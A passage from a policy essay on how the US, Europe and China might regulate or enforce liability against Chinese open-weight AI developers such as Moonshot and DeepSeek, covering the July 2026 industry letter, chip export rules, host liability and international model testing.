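The hospital would also need evidence, such as the results of the developer's safety tests. Under China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval to give foreign courts data stored in China. If the hospital won anyway, the court could seize what the developer owned in the United States. To collect the rest of the money, the hospital would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty requires the Chinese court to do so.

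Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that judgments may be hard to enforce against a developer that lacks substantial assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. That might work between the United States and France, where Mistral is based, but an agreement with China looks much less likely. Weil also warns that strict liability in one country could push AI development to other countries.

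The invented example of the $1 billion disasters shows how much enforcement matters. A developer with $35 billion, but only $10 million that a court can reach, has the same incentive as a developer with $10 million in total. It would refuse the $5 million precaution, which is worth taking only for a developer that stands to lose more than about $21 million.

Even uncertain enforcement gives a developer some reason to take precautions. A developer able to pay for every disaster would save $500 million in expected damages by taking the $5 million precaution. If victims had only a 1% chance of collecting, the developer would save $5 million, just enough to cover the cost. But a precaution that halved the risk and cost $100 million would cover its cost only if victims had at least a 20% chance of collecting. Weak enforcement might therefore still persuade a developer to filter its training data,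 but not to delay a valuable release for long.

If a foreign company wants to keep selling in a country, a court there can pressure it by banning it from doing business. American homeowners sued Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese plasterboard manufacturer, because its boards gave off corrosive gas. Taishan ignored the first case and then disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 2014 a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. The judge dismissed the claims against the state-owned group that ultimately controlled Taishan, because foreign states and the companies they own are largely immune from lawsuits.

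Nothing public suggests that the Chinese state owns a majority of Moonshot or DeepSeek, so neither could easily claim that immunity. The immunity would matter more if a government took over its leading laboratories. Even without it, Weil expects liability to have little influence on officials, since they respond more to political pressure than to the cost of damages.

The threat that worked on Taishan is weaker against a developer that gives its product away. If Moonshot gets the share of hosting revenue it has been seeking, an American court could order Microsoft, Amazon and Google to pay that money to Moonshot's victims. DeepSeek's licence requires no payment from hosts, so a court would have no such revenue to seize.

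### The dispute of July 2026

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. In June 2026 a panel of agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

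Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios reported that the model had revived efforts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. Officials also objected to distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have used it to steal American work. On 23 July, British and American government testers judged K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The immediate security case for a ban was therefore weak, although K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking by November.

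The industry letter came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, the investor Andreessen Horowitz and Arcee. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. The longer list published in August added Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

The signatories argued that open weights keep prices down and let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. The letter never mentions China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it.

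Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines to run models on. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, a coding tool with a model built on Kimi. Arcee's interest is less obvious because its models compete with Chinese ones, but a rule against foreign weights could easily become a rule against all open weights, including Arcee's.

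Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He denied ever having advocated a ban and argued that one would address neither of the dangers that worried him most. The greater was that an authoritarian government would have the most powerful AI, and he said the worst such model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and never released. The other was misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent such misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

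Amodei instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two would also benefit Anthropic by holding back its cheapest competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said that had never been the goal.

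The two sides agreed that a ban was a bad idea and that unlawful distillation called for targeted measures. They disagreed over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer probably depends on the kind of danger. Amodei's best example of attackers gaining more is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, where a company can install a repair in hours and where Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in.

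Tech Policy Press published a sensible middle position, which is that banning open models is a terrible idea but open models still aren't exempt from duties to reduce risk.

### What has the United States done since?

By 20 November, the United States had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their open-weight models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had taken no such action against the developers of open-weight models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House framework from the summer sets up cooperation with developers before release and expressly doesn't restrict open models afterwards.

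Officials have since discussed a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Two House committee chairmen are also investigating American companies' use of these models and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

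The firmest action has been on chips, with a new export rule on 16 November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from early December, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing. It says a middle path is more likely than either.

### What would a ban involve?

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Much depends on whether the government stops American sites from offering the files, stops companies from using them, or makes it illegal to have a copy.

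A ban on offering the files for download would inconvenience honest users, while everyone else would get them from a foreign site. A ban on business use would work fairly well against companies with lawyers and auditors, but those companies are the least likely to attack a hospital. Only a ban on possession would target private misuse, and the police can't search every computer for a file. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

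Any ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from a Moonshot model. A narrow definition would let companies avoid the ban by making small changes to a model, while a broad one would apply to American developers.

The US Constitution may set another limit. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system protect speech either way.

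The Entity List would be an awkward substitute for a ban. It mainly controls what people supply to a listed company, so it could hurt Moonshot's access to chips and cloud services. It does much less to restrict people who download files Moonshot has already given away.

### Who is still within reach?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint. One objection, published in Just Security, is that controls on exporting open models would force developers to check every customer, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Such controls would also do nothing about weights that a Chinese company publishes from China.

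The table compares parties that an American or European government can regulate wherever the developer is.

| Party | Possible measure | Harm it could reduce | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Remove dangerous models; keep safety information attached to copies | Casual misuse and accidental use of an unsafe version | Misuse by anyone who has a copy or finds one abroad |
| Cloud companies | Check customers, watch for abuse and close accounts | Fraud and hacking through hosted models | Misuse on private machines or foreign services |
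| Deployers | Test the product, supervise its use and disclose the model | Bad advice, data leaks and some fraud by customers | Attacks by people who don't need the product |
| Public buyers | Refuse to buy certain models | Spying and failures in government systems | Harm to everyone else |
| Chip exporters | Refuse sales or check who controls the buyer | Danger from models that developers haven't trained yet | Danger from every model already published |

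Cloud companies are the most useful of these for the largest models. K3 is too large for most people to run on their own machines, so most users have to run it on someone else's. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also says that the firms that provide access to models are often the best positioned to act.

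But a criminal can rent bare machines instead of a ready-made service. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory for K3, and at $2 per GPU-hour they would cost about $770 a day. The cloud company would see an ordinary customer renting 16 chips, but not the requests the customer typed. It could check the customer's identity, which would help investigators later and might deter some criminals, but it couldn't filter the requests without inspecting private work.

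In 2025 the administration considered a stricter rule for hosts. Axios reports that a draft order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Such a rule would give victims of a breach a solvent company to sue, which is the main advantage of holding a domestic party liable for a foreign developer's mistakes. It would also encourage hosts to test models before offering them.

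However, a host can't filter the training data or guarantee the behaviour of a model it didn't train. Amazon could perhaps bear the risk, but a small hosting company would probably drop Chinese models, and its customers would move to Amazon or a service abroad. Requiring hosts to run reasonable tests and respond to reports of abuse would keep much of the benefit without demanding an impossible guarantee. The requirement should cover American models too, since a breach is just as harmful whichever country the model comes from.

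The plan to disclose Chinese models targets deployers, but customers can learn little about a product's safety from the country where its model was developed. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate and protected. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, replies that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. He may be right, since a model can write insecure code or follow a malicious instruction wherever it runs. Testing the finished product would reveal such problems more reliably than a notice on a website would.

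A notice would not have helped the pensioner either. A government can require the email company to watch its customers' accounts whether the company uses Qwen, Inkling or a closed model, so a foreign developer is a smaller problem for everyday fraud through commercial services than it first appears.

Governments have the most control over what they buy, but their rules may lag behind what their agencies already use. Reuters found in September that an American government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Zhou describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose similar limits on the Defense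 Department, and names companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu).

The defence bill also covers models substantially derived from the restricted ones, including through distillation. It could therefore bar Inkling, an American base model, depending on how officials read "substantially". Zhou expects such rules to discourage government suppliers from using Chinese models elsewhere in their business. That may reduce spying on contractors, but it could also deprive small firms of the cheap models they build on. The rules would not stop criminals from using the models, because criminals don't bid for government contracts.

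Chip controls apply before anyone has trained a dangerous model. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new US rule limits chip sales to overseas data centres that rent out computing. Sellers and data centres must check whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls the customer. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

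Such a rule could delay Moonshot's next model and give defenders more time. It can't affect K3.1 Pro, and it delays useful Chinese models as much as dangerous ones. It also gives Moonshot no reason to test its models, because the required checks cover who owns the customer, not how safely the customer releases its models.

### What will China allow?

Only the Chinese government can easily stop Moonshot from publishing weights. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing didn't see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. President Xi's July speech left room for a different decision later. His first point on international AI development was to "persist in openness and common benefit", but his second was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure security and control. Webster reads the speech as expressing an unresolved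 tension, not a promise to keep releasing weights.

Open releases benefit China by putting Chinese technology into workflows around the world and challenging American companies' prices. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, which was to give something away, sell related products and profit from customers' dependence.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop the releases than political dissent. Some observers expect it to stop them once models could help dissidents organise, but he doubts this because the state already monitors China's internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. If cyberattacks are the main concern, the sharp improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro should have made officials more cautious.

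On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

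Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the proposal, so the draft had not ended major releases. But even simplified licensing could let the Chinese state examine a restricted model before it spreads, which no American law can guarantee.

The Chinese government would use that power for China's benefit. Suppose a release would bring China $100 million in benefits and do $20 million of harm there and $300 million abroad. A government that counted only domestic effects would approve it. This is the same externality as when a developer ignores harm to strangers, except that the government is ignoring harm to foreigners. China's interests are closest to everyone else's when the harm would also reach China, as a pandemic would, and furthest when the likely victims are American companies.

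### Could countries test models together?

The British and American evaluation of K3 shows that governments can test a foreign model before its weights are released. The testers published their findings a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights, which was possible because Moonshot staged the release. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned software makers and asked Moonshot to delay the release, but they couldn't have forced it to.

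Amodei thinks mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, so even China's government would need to take part. He believes cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. Testing for biological risks therefore seems a realistic place to start. Testers in each country could run an agreed set of biology tests and report whether a model passed, without handing over its weights. Agreeing on cybersecurity tests would be harder, because governments use hacking skills to spy on one another.

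Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making every model's access to the American market depend on such tests. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also from Just Security, makes a similar proposal that puts testing before restriction. The first proposal would treat American and Chinese companies alike and give a developer that wanted American subscribers or hosting revenue a real reason to comply. A developer that gave its weights away and earned little in the United States would have less to lose by refusing. Excluding its model from the market would protect law-abiding customers, but the weights would remain online.

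### Can American releases replace Chinese ones?

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving people a better alternative to Chinese open models. American laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

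Chinese models are popular partly because American laboratories release weights too irregularly for companies to plan around, and the proposal addresses this. It also cites government tests in which the safeguards on DeepSeek's models were much easier to bypass than those on American ones. If more businesses built on American weights, more victims of a defective model could sue its developer at home. The independent evaluation would also put a check on the developer before release.

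Timing could undermine the trade. The best open-weight models have recently been three to ten months behind closed ones on most tests. If a laboratory published its models a year late, they would be weaker than the latest Kimi, and customers would have little reason to switch. Publishing them after three months would reduce the laboratory's sales and might add to what attackers can do, so the evaluation might block the most attractive releases.

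Congress would also have to define the safe harbour narrowly. Sharing evidence of an attack is useful, but the largest laboratories could use the same meetings to coordinate their prices or release dates, which could hurt the small firms that the proposal is meant to help. A regular supply of American models would change what honest customers choose, but someone who wanted to break into a hospital could still use whichever model was best at it, including a Chinese one downloaded months before.
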